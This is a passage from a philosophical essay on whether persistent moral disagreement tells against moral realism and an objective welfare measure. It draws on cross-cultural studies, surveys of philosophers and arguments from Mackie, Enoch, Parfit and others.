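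A more carefully studied case comes from the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who wanted to explain why some kinds of violence among white Americans are more common in the South than in the North. In one experiment, a man working for the researchers bumped into some male students in a corridor at the University of Michigan and swore at them. Levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose by 79% in insulted southerners and 33% in insulted northerners. Among students who weren't insulted, they rose by 42% in southerners and 39% in northerners.

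An angry man doesn't necessarily think violence is right, so another of their experiments is more relevant to morality. The researchers sent employers across the United States letters from a fictitious job applicant who admitted killing a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. Southern employers sent more sympathetic replies than northern ones. When the applicant confessed to car theft instead, southerners were no more lenient than northerners.

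Cohen and Nisbett attribute the difference to a "culture of honor" in the South, which permits a harsh response even to a minor insult. Many of the region's early settlers descended from herders in places such as Scotland. A thief could steal a herd in one night, so a herder gained from a reputation for violent revenge.

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias tentatively argue that this disagreement might well survive in ideal conditions, because southerners and northerners don't seem to differ about the facts of an insult, and neither group is obviously confused or biased. But nobody asked the employers to defend their attitudes, compare them with their other beliefs or consider where they came from. A southerner who learned that his views on insults had once helped protect cattle might keep those views, or he might decide that he doesn't need them if he has no cattle. The experiments therefore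 give good evidence of a fundamental disagreement, but almost none about whether it would survive long reflection.

### Accidents and intentions

That it is worse to harm someone on purpose than by accident seems to be one of the most basic moral ideas. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested whether people everywhere accept it. They told short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, and two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Eastern Europe.

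The stories concerned theft, hitting someone, poisoning a village well and breaking a food taboo. In one version of the theft story a man steals another man's bag, and in another he takes it because he thinks it is his own. Some versions included a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it, but not whether the man meant to do it. Participants used five-point scales to rate how bad the act was, how much punishment or reward the man deserved, and what others would think of him.

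Across all the societies, an intentional or motivated act had five times the odds of a rating one step harsher. The factor was 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only 1.5 for the food taboo. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. Intention had no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or the people of Yasawa, an island in Fiji. Even for poisoning a well, intention made little or no difference to the Himba, the Yasawans or the Hadza of Tanzania.

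Barrett and colleagues also asked about possible excuses for hitting someone. People in all ten societies largely excused a man who hit someone in self-defense or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. People in Los Angeles treated insanity and honest mistakes as strong excuses, while people in Yasawa did not treat them as excuses at all. In another story, the man hit a weak person because he believed that toughening up the weak was praiseworthy, though his community disagreed. His sincere belief did not lead people in any of the societies to judge him less harshly. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a weak form of belief in moral objectivity may be nearly universal, though such a belief could still be false.

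In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* (2016), the anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that people in different societies were answering the same question. He points out that the Yasawans gave nearly the same mild rating to every act, including poisoning a well, and may have thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale. The theft in the story was also between strangers, but nearly all Yasawans know each other, and other research suggests that they find stealing from outsiders more acceptable. Clark Barrett conceded in reply that "some, much, or all" of the variation might come from differences in how people interpreted the stories, which would not be real moral disagreement.

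The way people in Madagascar respond to incest could easily lead an outsider to conclude, wrongly, that they don't care about intention. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) reports that they expect catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related. They also believe that innocent people may suffer for it and that the whole community must help repair the damage. But when Astuti and Bloch looked at how people reason about other kinds of wrongdoing, and then about incest itself, they found that people understood the role of intention perfectly well. People were considering both who was to blame and the more disturbing question of what incest would do to their society.

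People in industrial societies also ignore intentions at times. Barrett and colleagues mention speeding, for which a driver is liable whether or not he meant to speed. According to *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, people everywhere judge some cases only by what someone visibly did and what followed. Societies may therefore differ in where they apply a rule about intentions rather than in whether they have one. But at least some of the variation should be taken seriously, because the Yasawans treated self-defence as an excuse and so weren't simply giving every story the same answer.

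### What sixty societies praise

Researchers who look for moral agreement find a great deal of it. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory implies that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting property.

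They searched an archive of ethnographies for 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's regions, and collected 3,460 paragraphs about morality. Three people decided which paragraphs described one of the seven behaviours as good or bad. This produced 962 observations, and in 961 of them the behaviour was considered good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired stealing openly from others because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of them. Seven other paragraphs recorded that the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

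This is strong evidence against the idea that moral codes vary without limit, but weaker evidence that people agree about what to do. The researchers told the coders to count even a passing mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. On average, a society's records contained evidence for only 4.4 of the seven values and didn't mention the others. The coders' first decisions about fairness agreed little better than chance, though they later settled their differences by discussion.

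The broad categories also hide disagreement. Curry and colleagues counted avenging a relative as a way of helping one's family and revenge for an injury as a form of reciprocity. A society that praised vengeance and one that praised gratitude would both have counted as approving of reciprocity. In an older set of records they cite, only 90 of 168 societies treated revenge by a victim's kin as legitimate. People in the other 78 presumably valued their families too, but disagreed with those 90 about what family loyalty permits.

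People who share all seven values can also rank them differently. Curry and colleagues found 18 further passages in which the values conflicted, and in half of them helping one's family conflicted with helping one's group. A man who hides his guilty brother from the village and a neighbour who turns her own brother in may both believe in loyalty to family and to the group. Both sides of the dispute over the Oxford typhoid trial likewise think it good to prevent disease and bad to harm volunteers. If their disagreement is fundamental, it is about how much weight to give each consideration.

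### Are countries growing more alike?

If moral disagreement came mostly from ignorance and isolation, we might expect it to shrink as countries became richer and had more contact with one another. The World Values Survey provides some evidence on this. Its data from 406,185 people in 76 countries show that values moved apart between 1981 and 2022. Countries' average answers diverged on 27 of 40 questions that appeared in every round.

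Countries diverged most on questions about personal freedom and obedience. The variation between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia, and by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. In Australia, the share of people who named obedience as important fell from 39% in the first survey to 18% in the most recent one. In Pakistan, it rose from 32% to 49%. Much of the overall divergence comes from rich Western countries becoming more permissive while Asian and African countries changed little. Neighbouring countries have meanwhile grown more alike, and the overall divergence has slowed.

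Some evidence points the other way. The London School of Economics (LSE, 2026) reports an analysis by Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna of nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries. People with more education tended to hold values closer to those of the United States, Britain and Western Europe. Both findings can be true, because educated people can be closer to Western values than others in their country even while the countries' averages move apart.

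Education may help people discover moral truths, as a realist might say, but schools also pass on the values of those who design them. A correlation between schooling and Western opinions can't distinguish these explanations. The divergence between countries also doesn't show that their disagreements are radical. Wealth and foreign trade fall far short of ideal conditions for inquiry. Countries with similar religions also have similar values, even after accounting for wealth and location. Someone who condemns homosexuality because he believes God forbids it may disagree with his critics mainly about whether God exists and what God has commanded.

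### Disagreement among philosophers

Philosophers have had more time, training and exposure to opposing arguments than most people, so their disagreements are more likely to be radical. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, they split fairly evenly among the three main theories of right action. *Consequentialists*, of whom utilitarians are the best known, think only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. *Deontologists* think some acts are wrong even when they would do the most good. *Virtue ethicists* start from what a person of good character would do.

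| Question | Answer | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|---|
| Right action | Virtue ethics | 37% |
| | Deontology | 32% |
| | Consequentialism | 31% |
| Moral realism | Realism | 62% |
| | Anti-realism | 26% |
| Moral judgements | Cognitivism (they are beliefs) | 69% |
| | Non-cognitivism | 21% |

No theory of right action was close to a majority among the philosophers surveyed: 25% chose only virtue ethics, 21% only consequentialism and 20% only deontology. They could choose more than one theory, and about 15% gave a combined answer.

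They agree much more about particular practices. In an online survey of 364 philosophers, about nine in ten of them ethicists, a clear majority agreed on most of roughly 100 issues. Among those who specialised in punishment, 85% thought the death penalty should be illegal. Of those with an opinion, 91% thought abortion should be legal in the first three months of pregnancy, and 82.5% thought it should be legal in the second three months. Only a few questions divided them evenly, including abortion in the last three months, the main justification of punishment, and the choice between moral theories.

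The philosophers had volunteered through two popular philosophy websites, so they may not have been typical. But the same pattern appeared among 48 ethicists from randomly chosen American universities and colleges. All of them condemned chattel slavery, dangerous child labour, and imprisoning or killing people for their religious beliefs.

Philosophers with rival moral theories often reach the same verdict. A consequentialist may oppose the death penalty because it does no good, and a deontologist because it violates a right. But liberals outnumbered conservatives among these philosophers by about ten to one, so shared politics might explain their agreement better than shared reflection. The agreement therefore may not show that moral disputes tend to disappear when people think about them carefully.

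There is some evidence against this. In the larger group, 80% of conservatives wanted background checks for all gun sales, and 47% wanted to abolish the death penalty. But politics made a large difference on abortion. Only 11% of conservatives thought it should be legal in the first three months, compared with 91% of everyone with an opinion. In the smaller group, 75% of conservatives thought so, but there were too few of them for the figure to be reliable. If a profession with more conservatives would have had a different majority view, the existing majority is weak evidence of what careful thought leads to.

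The size of the majority also depends on whom researchers ask. About 80% of the philosophers who specialised in assisted dying or euthanasia thought these practices morally permissible. By contrast, *Bioethics Should Not Seek to Reflect Public Opinion* (Gregg, 2024) reports a survey in which only half of American bioethicists, the same share as the public, thought that clinicians may help patients to die. *Survey: bioethicists' views on bioethical issues*, the paper on that survey, reports that 824 of the 1,713 people contacted completed it and that 87% thought abortion permissible. Philosophers and bioethicists therefore seem to agree about abortion but differ about assisted death, though the questions weren't identical.

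None of this removes the disagreement over theory. Philosophers have debated utilitarianism for more than two centuries without settling it, though few disputes have had better conditions for resolution. Even so, it is hard to say that any philosopher's conditions have been ideal, because philosophers disagree about the right method for testing moral beliefs and so have no agreed way to tell whether someone has applied it well.

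### Same aim, different verdict

A realist could try to explain even the disagreement over theory by people's limited time and brainpower. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) present a mathematical model in which people with the same moral aim reach different verdicts because reasoning takes time and effort.

In their model, the aim is to choose the act that produces the most welfare over all future time. Nobody can calculate this in full, so everyone has to simplify. The number of people and relationships that someone keeps track of is the *breadth* of her reasoning, and the number of steps into the future that she considers is its *depth*. If b is the breadth and H the depth, a simple version of the cost is:

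Cost = αb + βbHᵖ

Here α is the effort needed to keep track of one item, β is the effort needed to follow it into the future, and p, which is at least 1, sets how quickly the effort grows as one looks further ahead. When total effort is fixed, anyone who considers more people must look less far ahead.

Kanwal and colleagues illustrate this with a small social network of two extremists, two moderates, and a "connector" who links them. A moderator can penalise the extremists alone or penalise the connector as well. Welfare falls when people hold extreme views and when connected people are far apart. The model gives these results, where a number closer to zero is better:

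| Steps considered | Penalise extremists only | Penalise connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Unlimited | −0.634 | −0.955 |

Penalising the connector quickly stops extreme views from spreading, so it looks better to someone who considers only two steps. But it also makes the connector resentful, and the resentment gradually reaches everyone. Someone who considers ten steps will therefore leave the connector alone, which is better in the long run.

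The network has five people and six links, so its breadth is 11. If α, β and p are all 1, looking two steps ahead takes 33 units and looking ten steps ahead takes 121. A moderator with 33 units and one with 121 could share every value and still disagree. The first might treat the extremists and the connector as a single group. She could then look further ahead with the same 33 units, but she could no longer penalise only the extremists.

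Kanwal and colleagues suggest that moral theories are ways of saving effort. Utilitarians consider many people and combine their interests in a simple way. Deontologists use rules to exclude most options before comparing the rest. Contractualists, who ask whether anyone could reasonably object to an act, consider fewer people in more detail. Virtue ethicists rely on trained habits, which work well when there is no time to think.

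The model describes a real and probably common source of disagreement. Two people who want death penalty policy to do as much good as possible might disagree because one considers only deterrence while the other also considers wrongful convictions and the effect on juries. But the model assumes that people share an aim and doesn't show how often they do. Kanwal and colleagues accept that people may also disagree about welfare itself.

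Some moral disagreements remain even when there is almost nothing to calculate, so the difficulty of reasoning can't explain them. In the earlier choice between policies A and B, every result was known, yet a utilitarian would choose A for its higher total and someone who gave priority to the worst-off person would choose B. Neither would change her mind with more time. The same is true of W. D. Ross's promise example, in which he stipulated how much good each act would do.

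### How could anyone show that a disagreement is radical?

Some recorded moral disagreements, such as those over honour, the treatment of animals and the choice between moral theories, are probably fundamental, but nobody has yet shown that any are radical. The researchers recorded what people thought in ordinary conditions, not what they would think after removing every source of error, so their findings don't show whether the disagreements would persist or disappear. A realist who is confident that everyone would eventually agree goes as far beyond the evidence as a sceptic who is confident that they would not.

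A better study would begin with a large difference between two groups. Suppose 80% of people in one region and 20% in another think a man may hit someone who insults his family. The researchers would choose participants with nothing to gain from either answer and ask them to retell the case in their own words, to check that both groups understood it the same way. They would then measure the factual beliefs that might matter, such as whether a man who ignores an insult will suffer further attacks, and give everyone the best available evidence about them.

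The participants would next spend weeks or months examining the strongest arguments on both sides and checking their views for consistency. They would do this alone or with people from their own region, since a mixed group might reach agreement through social pressure. A control group would discuss an unrelated subject for just as long, to show how much opinions change anyway. If the original gap of 60 percentage points fell to 10, most of the disagreement was not radical. If it fell only to 55 among people who understood each other's arguments and agreed about the facts, that would be the best evidence yet that some moral disagreement is radical, though more reflection might still have narrowed the gap.

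The hardest part would be deciding in advance what counts as a source of error. Suppose Ann supports the death penalty because someone murdered her brother. Some philosophers would say that grief distorts her judgement, and others that it helps her understand what murder is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers confident estimates of radical disagreement premature until philosophers settle such questions. They would have to settle them without first looking at people's verdicts. Otherwise, a utilitarian could make the disagreement disappear by counting every concern for honour as a bias, and a defender of honour could do the same by counting indifference to insults as a lack of moral understanding.

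## Does persistent disagreement show that there is no objective measure?

The simplest argument from disagreement is that people disagree about what is good, so there is no fact about what is good. For example, the ancient Greeks thought slavery permissible and people today think it wrong, so there is supposedly no objective truth about slavery. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, goes through ten arguments from moral disagreement and treats this one as a plain fallacy. The premises show only that no view of slavery has always had everyone's support. The Greeks may have been wrong. The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that neither side is mistaken, but nobody would accept it without already rejecting objective moral truth.

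Some people conclude that there is no objective measure because they think it arrogant to tell another society that its values are false. Enoch answers that such arrogance may be a good reason to keep quiet, but it is not evidence about whether the values are false.

Another argument assumes that moral truths are self-evident, in the sense that anyone who understands one will accept it. If so, Greeks who understood the claim that slavery is wrong could not have denied it. This is a problem for hedonists who think that anyone who understands the claim that pleasure is the sole good will see that it is true. But most realists can say that moral truths, like most truths, take work to discover. They must then explain how people discover them.

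### Mackie's argument from relativity

Most modern discussion starts from a version that the error theorist J. L. Mackie published in 1977 and called the argument from relativity. Mackie began with the variation in moral codes between societies, between periods, and between classes in the same society. He granted that disagreement among scientists doesn't show there are no scientific facts. But he thought that scientists disagree because they are guessing from too little evidence, while moral disagreement comes from people living in different ways. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, rather than adopting monogamy because they have seen that it is right. A realist, Mackie said, has to treat the world's moral codes as "perceptions, most of them seriously inadequate and badly distorted, of objective values". He thought it far more plausible that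 the codes reflect ways of life.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* presents this as an inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning a doctor uses when she infers measles from a rash. Folke Tersman, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral disagreement, doubts that it works as one. Suppose Mackie is right that people approve of monogamy because they grew up with it. That could be so if monogamy really were the best arrangement, and it could equally be so if no arrangement were objectively better than any other. The explanation is neutral on whether moral facts exist. Tersman therefore separates two claims:

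- The best explanation of the variation in moral codes implies that there are no moral facts.
- The best explanation of the variation does not imply that there are moral facts.

Mackie needed the first, but his explanation supports only the second.

The second claim still has some use. Explaining every report of a ghost by draughts and tired eyes does not prove that there are no ghosts, but it removes one reason for believing in them. If ways of life also explained why people agree on some moral questions, and why they make moral judgements at all, we would not need moral facts to explain anything we observe. This would weaken the case of realists who use moral agreement as evidence. Michael Smith, for instance, points out that people once argued fiercely over slavery and no longer do. Rosen (2013), in *Non-Religious Ethics?*, weakens that evidence by noting that people in the ancient world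 also agreed about slavery, but thought it acceptable. He thinks the change was a huge moral improvement, but doubts that there is more agreement about slavery now than there was then.

Other realists don't rely on agreement. Enoch, for example, defends realism by arguing that nobody can sincerely deliberate about what to do without supposing that there are facts about what they ought to do. If that argument is sound, Mackie's explanation of moral codes doesn't undermine it.

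### The missing premise about knowledge

Disagreement counts directly against moral facts only if their existence would make disagreement less likely. By itself it wouldn't. Guesses about how many people in Oxford had a headache on 1 January 1800 would vary widely, though there is a right answer. The missing premise is that people can find the moral facts out. David Wiggins put it this way: "If X is true, then X will under favourable circumstances command convergence." With this premise, the argument becomes:

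1. If there are moral facts, people in good conditions for inquiry can come to know them.
2. So if there are moral facts, people in good conditions will tend to agree.
3. People in fairly good conditions, such as moral philosophers, go on disagreeing.
4. So there are probably no moral facts.

A realist could deny the first premise and say that perhaps there are moral facts but nobody can discover them. Russ Shafer-Landau, himself a realist, calls this "a logically coherent position that contains about zero appeal". It would be especially unappealing to someone who wants a welfare measure, since the measure was meant to settle disputes such as the one over the Oxford typhoid trial, and a standard that nobody could know to be correct can't settle them.

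Sampson sets out another argument for the premise, a positive one from Richard Rowland, in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*. If it is wrong to eat meat, that fact affects how somebody ought to live. A fact that no possible person could discover would not affect how anybody ought to live. So there are no undiscoverable facts about right and wrong. A realist may question the second step, because it seems possible that a patient ought to have a drug even though nobody could ever find out that it would cure him. But most realists want moral knowledge to be possible, so they usually accept some form of the premise.

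Some invented numbers show how much depends on it. Suppose Ann starts out undecided and gives realism a probability of 50%. She thinks that if there are no moral facts, disagreement as persistent as what we actually find is 90% likely. Let F be her starting confidence in moral facts, D₁ the probability of such disagreement if there are moral facts, and D₀ its probability if there are none. Her confidence after taking the disagreement into account should be:

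F × D₁ / (F × D₁ + (1 − F) × D₀)

If she thinks moral facts would be hard to find, she might set D₁ at 60%. Her confidence is then 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.45), or 40%. If she thinks people in good conditions would easily find them, she might set D₁ at 10%, and her confidence falls to 10%.

| If there are moral facts, they are | Chance of persistent disagreement | Ann's confidence in realism afterwards |
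|---|---|---|
| Impossible to discover | 90% | 50% |
| Hard to discover | 60% | 40% |
| Easy to discover | 10% | 10% |

The observed disagreement is the same in every row. The rows differ only in the assumption about how easily people could discover moral facts, and changing that assumption is enough to move the effect of the disagreement from none to severe.

Ann's starting point also matters. If she had begun at 80%, she would end at 73% in the second case and 31% in the third. Enoch similarly argues that whether the absence of moral facts best explains disagreement depends partly on how plausible realism was before disagreement was considered. The argument from disagreement can therefore rarely settle the matter alone.

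Appealing to undiscoverable moral facts protects realism only partly. Suppose Ann divides her initial 50% confidence in realism into 40% for moral facts that people could easily discover and 10% for facts that nobody could. After she takes persistent disagreement into account, her total confidence in realism is about 22%, and more than two-thirds of that is confidence in undiscoverable facts. A realist who wants to defend more than this must show that people would probably go on disagreeing even if there were moral facts they could easily discover.

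### Interests and errors

Realists offer many reasons why people might miss the moral truth. The least controversial is that people are often wrong about the non-moral facts. Enoch, though a realist, finds it hard to believe that this explains all moral disagreement. A Nazi who learned that Jews feel pain and humiliation just as other people do would not necessarily come to believe in human rights.

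He puts more weight on self-interest. Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that well-off people should give almost all their money to famine relief, and that not doing so is nearly as bad as murder. If they are right, it is easy to see why almost everyone disagrees, because anyone who agreed would have to give up most of what she owns or think of herself as a terrible person. People rarely have that much to lose by accepting a mathematical theorem. Scientific questions that affect people's interests or religious convictions, such as evolution, also provoke more disagreement than other scientific questions.

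If interests distort moral beliefs, people's moral views should tend to suit their interests, and they often do. It would have been surprising if the American South had opposed slavery while the North defended it. A realist can explain Mackie's example in the same way. People who have built their lives around a marriage custom have a strong motive not to discover that it is wrong, so their moral beliefs will follow their way of life whether or not there are moral facts.

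This is a good reply because it raises the probability of disagreement given realism, which moves Ann from the bottom row of the table towards the middle. But it doesn't give her a reason to become a realist, since someone who denies moral facts can equally say that interests shape moral beliefs. It also explains some disputes much better than others. For example, people don't gain financially from believing that a life in Nozick's experience machine would be bad, or that one ought to keep a promise when breaking it would do exactly as much good.

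Philosophers' disagreements, such as their almost even split over theories of right action, are the hardest to explain in this way. Sampson reports Brian Leiter's explanation, which draws on Nietzsche, that philosophers have different psychological needs, each finds arguments for the morality that suits him, and there are no moral facts "to stand in the way". As Sampson notes, Leiter says little about what these needs are. A realist could accept that they exist and treat them as another source of error. To choose between the two accounts, we would need to know whether the convergence premise is true, that is, whether moral facts, if there were any, would be strong enough evidence to overcome such needs.

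Enoch gives a bolder reply, using the example of Joan and John, who are both careful and sober but get different answers to the same long calculation. We would infer from the disagreement itself that one of them had made a mistake, not that the calculation has no correct answer or that both reasoned faultlessly. Enoch thinks a realist may likewise infer that someone in a moral dispute has made a mistake, even if nobody can say what it is.

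Enoch is right that a disagreement can appear faultless without being so. But the comparison with Joan and John helps realists less than it seems to. They can check each other's working, and in most cases one of them will find the mistake and admit it. We assume there is a hidden mistake because people so often find one. Philosophers have spent decades checking each other's arguments about utilitarianism and have found many mistakes without coming to agree, so the assumption has much less support in their case. Enoch grants that, for someone undecided about realism, such cases carry some weight against it.

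### Is secular ethics too young to have reached agreement?

Derek Parfit hoped that moral disagreement would fade with time. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he wrote that "Non-Religious Ethics is at a very early stage", because only recently had a majority openly disbelieved in God. He added that nobody could yet predict whether people would reach agreement in ethics as they have in mathematics.

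Rosen raises two difficulties. First, secular people disagree with each other about life and death, justice and equality, so religion can't be the only obstacle. Second, thinkers in the main Christian tradition held that human reason can recognise what is good without revelation, so they did not treat morality as a set of arbitrary commands. Catholic moralists took much of their ethics from Aristotle. If so, religious belief held back moral reasoning less than Parfit supposed.

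In *Is “Secular Moral Theory” Really Relatively Young?* (Leiter Reports, 2009), Leiter doubts that secular moral theory is young. An ethics course may begin with Aristotle, while no physics course begins with Aristotle's physics. Even if we count only modern work, secular ethics is about 250 years old and secular biology about 150, yet biologists have achieved much more.

Some philosophers who replied to Leiter defended Parfit. Bill Edmundson dated the change to secular ethics in the English-speaking world to the late nineteenth century, when Sidgwick's influence replaced that of the theologian William Paley. He argued that ethics could not become generally secular until biologists had explained human origins without a creator. Eric Schwitzgebel observed that there has also been little progress on consciousness since antiquity, though there are clearly facts about it, and concluded that "Some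 topics are just hard!" Another reply was that a field's age is the wrong thing to compare, because genome sequencing is very young and has advanced quickly.

If Edmundson's dates are right, secular ethics is roughly as old as secular biology is on Leiter's account, so its youth alone is a weak explanation for persistent disagreement. Schwitzgebel's comparison is better, because it gives an example of a subject that has facts but no agreement. But a realist who explains moral disagreement this way has to say that moral facts are hard to find, and the harder she says they are to find, the less reason she has to trust her own view of what they are.

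One merit of Parfit's reply is that future events could count against it. If people disagree about ethics only because the subject is young, disagreement should shrink as it matures. Parfit acknowledged that this might not happen in his later book *On What Matters*, where he tried to show that three rival moral theories lead to the same principles. He wrote that failure to resolve such disagreements "would give us reasons to doubt that there are any true principles". But he set no date for resolving them, so someone could still share his hope after any amount of further disagreement.

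### Questions that may have no answer

A realist can also concede that some moral questions have no correct answer. There is no exact number at which grains of sand become a heap, but a million grains certainly make one. Moral terms may be vague in the same way, or two values may have no common scale. People would then disagree about the unclear cases even if other moral questions had objective answers.

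Enoch is suspicious of this reply. If there is no fact about whether abortion is permissible, then someone who says it definitely is and someone who says it definitely isn't are both wrong, so the realist has two mistakes to explain instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that competent people should be able to notice when a question has no answer, and would then stop holding confident views about it. Yet the questions that capable people argue about most fiercely are often not the ones that look vague. And if a realist called every disputed question unanswerable, she would have few moral facts left to defend.

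The reply is more convincing for questions of degree, such as how much Phoebe's understanding of physics is worth relative to her happiness. Few philosophers would insist on an exact figure, so there plausibly isn't one. But this is a problem for anyone who wants a welfare measure, because a measure has to assign a number.

### Does the argument prove too much?

David Brink points out that when astronomers disagreed deeply about whether black holes exist, nobody concluded that there was no fact of the matter. Singh (2020), in *Moral Realism and Expert Disagreement*, extends the worry about disagreement from morality to philosophy as a whole. In an earlier PhilPapers survey, at least half of the respondents favoured the same answer on only 14 of 30 central philosophical questions. If disagreement among experts shows that a subject has no facts, there are no facts about free will or the nature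 of knowledge either.

An opponent of realism might answer that ethics, unlike the sciences, has no agreed method for settling disagreements. Physicists who disagree about a theory, for example, usually agree about which experimental result would settle the question. Enoch considers four things that people might mean by the claim that ethics has no such method.

- *People have no way to proceed at all.* This is false, since they draw analogies, look for inconsistencies and imagine themselves in other people's positions.
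- *They have no justified way to proceed.* This needs a separate argument, which would then do all the work.
- *No method is certain to convince everyone.* This is probably true, but people can resist a good argument because they are foolish or have something to lose.
- *No method has everyone's agreement.* This is also true, but it is one more disagreement, and whether disagreement counts against realism is what the argument was supposed to show.

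Enoch is right that none of these refutes realism. The last one even helps the realist somewhat, since people without a shared method would probably keep disagreeing whether or not there were moral facts. But without a shared method, they would also be less likely to find any facts that exist.

Thomas Pölzler, whose defence of the argument Singh discusses, draws a better contrast between moral and factual disagreement. Historians may disagree because documents are missing, and physicists because nobody has built the equipment to test a theory. Physical facts also explain many things besides what physicists believe, so there is independent reason to accept them. Singh answers that moral questions are difficult too, and that people hold to their views in moral disputes as they do in disputes about facts, instead of compromising as they would over a matter of taste. That behaviour is evidence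 of how people treat morality, but it is much weaker evidence for moral facts than we have for physical facts, because people could treat a question as factual and be mistaken.

The objection that it proves too much defeats the principle that expert disagreement always means there are no facts, but it is much weaker against the probabilistic version. Suppose an astronomer was 99% confident that there was a fact about whether black holes exist, and used Ann's figures of 60% and 90% for the chance of disagreement. Her confidence would fall only to about 98.5%, while Ann's fell from 50% to 40%. The reasoning is the same in both cases, but the astronomer's confidence falls less because she had so much other evidence.

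### Can the argument survive its own standard?

Philosophers disagree about moral realism as persistently as they disagree about morality. If disagreement about morality shows that there are no moral facts, then disagreement about moral realism shows that there is no fact about whether realism is true. In that case, it isn't true that realism is false, which is what the argument from disagreement was meant to show.

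Leiter accepts part of this. He allows that there may be no facts about the basic questions of metaphysics and the theory of knowledge. But he says the principle that long disagreement among experts is best explained by the absence of facts doesn't yet apply to itself, because philosophers have only recently begun to argue about it. Sampson replies that the principle would then become unacceptable if philosophers simply went on arguing. A worse problem is that the principle is itself a claim in metaphysics or the theory of knowledge, so if there are no facts in those subjects, there is no fact about whether it is correct.

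Pölzler offers a different defence. He suggests that bias and rationalisation prevent philosophers from seeing that there are no objective moral facts, so their disagreement about whether such facts exist doesn't show that the question has no answer. Singh objects that a realist could say the same about her opponents, and about moral disputes generally. This seems right, because anyone who attributes the philosophers' disagreement to bias needs a reason for not explaining moral disagreement the same way.

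The probabilistic version again does better, because Ann doesn't have to hold that disagreement always shows the absence of facts. She can ask how plausible that conclusion was in each case before considering the disagreement. The idea that moral facts neither exist nor fail to exist is hard to make sense of, so she can give it a very low probability, and disagreement among philosophers will not raise that probability much. The idea that there are no moral facts is much easier to understand, whether or not it is true. A realist may object that it is equally hard to make sense of torture being neither wrong nor not wrong. An error theorist will reply that if there are no moral facts, torture is not wrong, because nothing is, and that this is at least a consistent position.

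Persistent disagreement is still some evidence against moral facts that people can discover, and its strength depends on how easy those facts would be to discover. Philosophers also disagree about how easy that would be, so Ann should not be very confident in her figure of 60%. Whether persistent disagreement should also make her less confident in her moral beliefs is a question about knowledge, and it would arise even if realism were true.

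### Everyone agrees that pain is bad

A defender of the welfare measure might reply that almost everyone accepts that pain is bad, even though people dispute capital punishment and eating meat. If disagreement counts against objectivity, she could argue, this agreement should count in its favour.

Agreement that pain is bad is very weak evidence that its badness is stance-independent, because a subjectivist would expect that agreement too, just as she would expect agreement about Harris's worst possible misery. Suppose the agreement is 95% likely if pain's badness is stance-independent and 90% likely if people call pain bad only because they hate it. Someone who starts out 50% confident that its badness is stance-independent should then become about 51% confident.

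Singh reports that Hanno Sauer goes further and argues that widespread moral agreement is evidence against realism, because people usually discover objective truths through slow and difficult inquiry. Easy agreement therefore suggests that they aren't discovering anything. Singh replies that by the same reasoning, centuries of hard work and disagreement among philosophers would be evidence for realism, and he concludes that neither agreement nor disagreement is evidence either way. That conclusion is too quick, because evidence can support one side even when people disagree about which side it supports. But Sauer's point does apply to pain. Nobody needed an inquiry to find out that pain is bad, so the agreement about it doesn't look like the result of a successful inquiry.

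A larger problem is that the agreement covers too little. "Pain is bad" could mean any of three things, and people agree less about each than about the one before:

1. Pain is bad for the person who feels it.
2. Pain always makes an outcome worse, other things being equal.
3. Happiness and suffering are the only things that make an outcome better or worse.

Kant rejected the second. Rosen notes that Kant thought happiness is good only when it is deserved, and that deserved suffering is good. On his view, a world where a murderer suffers may be better than one where he flourishes. Many people reject the third. Sampson describes a case from Justin Horn in which some environmentalists believe that rivers and mountain ranges have value in themselves, while their opponents think such things matter only because they help sentient beings to flourish. Neither side seems to lack any relevant fact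 about rivers.

The welfare measure requires the third claim, and the agreement is about the first, which hedonism's rivals accept as well.

Persistent disagreement is a more serious problem for an objective welfare measure than for realism in general. A realist can say that people can discover *some* moral facts, such as the wrongness of slavery, while the correct general theory remains out of reach. A believer in the measure can't say this, because Value is a general theory. She also can't easily attribute the disagreement to self-interest. Self-interest may explain why rich people reject Singer's demands, but a philosopher gains nothing by believing that a mountain has value in itself.

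A hedonist also has to explain why so few philosophers share her view. Suppose there is a 30% chance that hedonism would be this unpopular if it were true and discoverable, and a 90% chance if it were false. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should then be 25% confident that hedonism is true and discoverable. A hedonist can dispute these figures by arguing that evolution and upbringing have given philosophers misleading intuitions about friendship and knowledge. But she would have to show that the same influences have not misled her about happiness.

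## When people disagree about what is good, are they talking about the same thing?

A hedonist who worries that few philosophers share her view assumes that the others disagree with her, but on some accounts of moral language they may not. Someone in Oxford who says "It is raining" doesn't contradict someone in Madrid who says "It is not raining", because they are talking about the weather in different places. Similarly, suppose that "good" refers to happiness when the hedonist uses it and to honour when her neighbour does. If she says that revenge is not good and he says that it is, both may be right, even though they obviously disagree about revenge.

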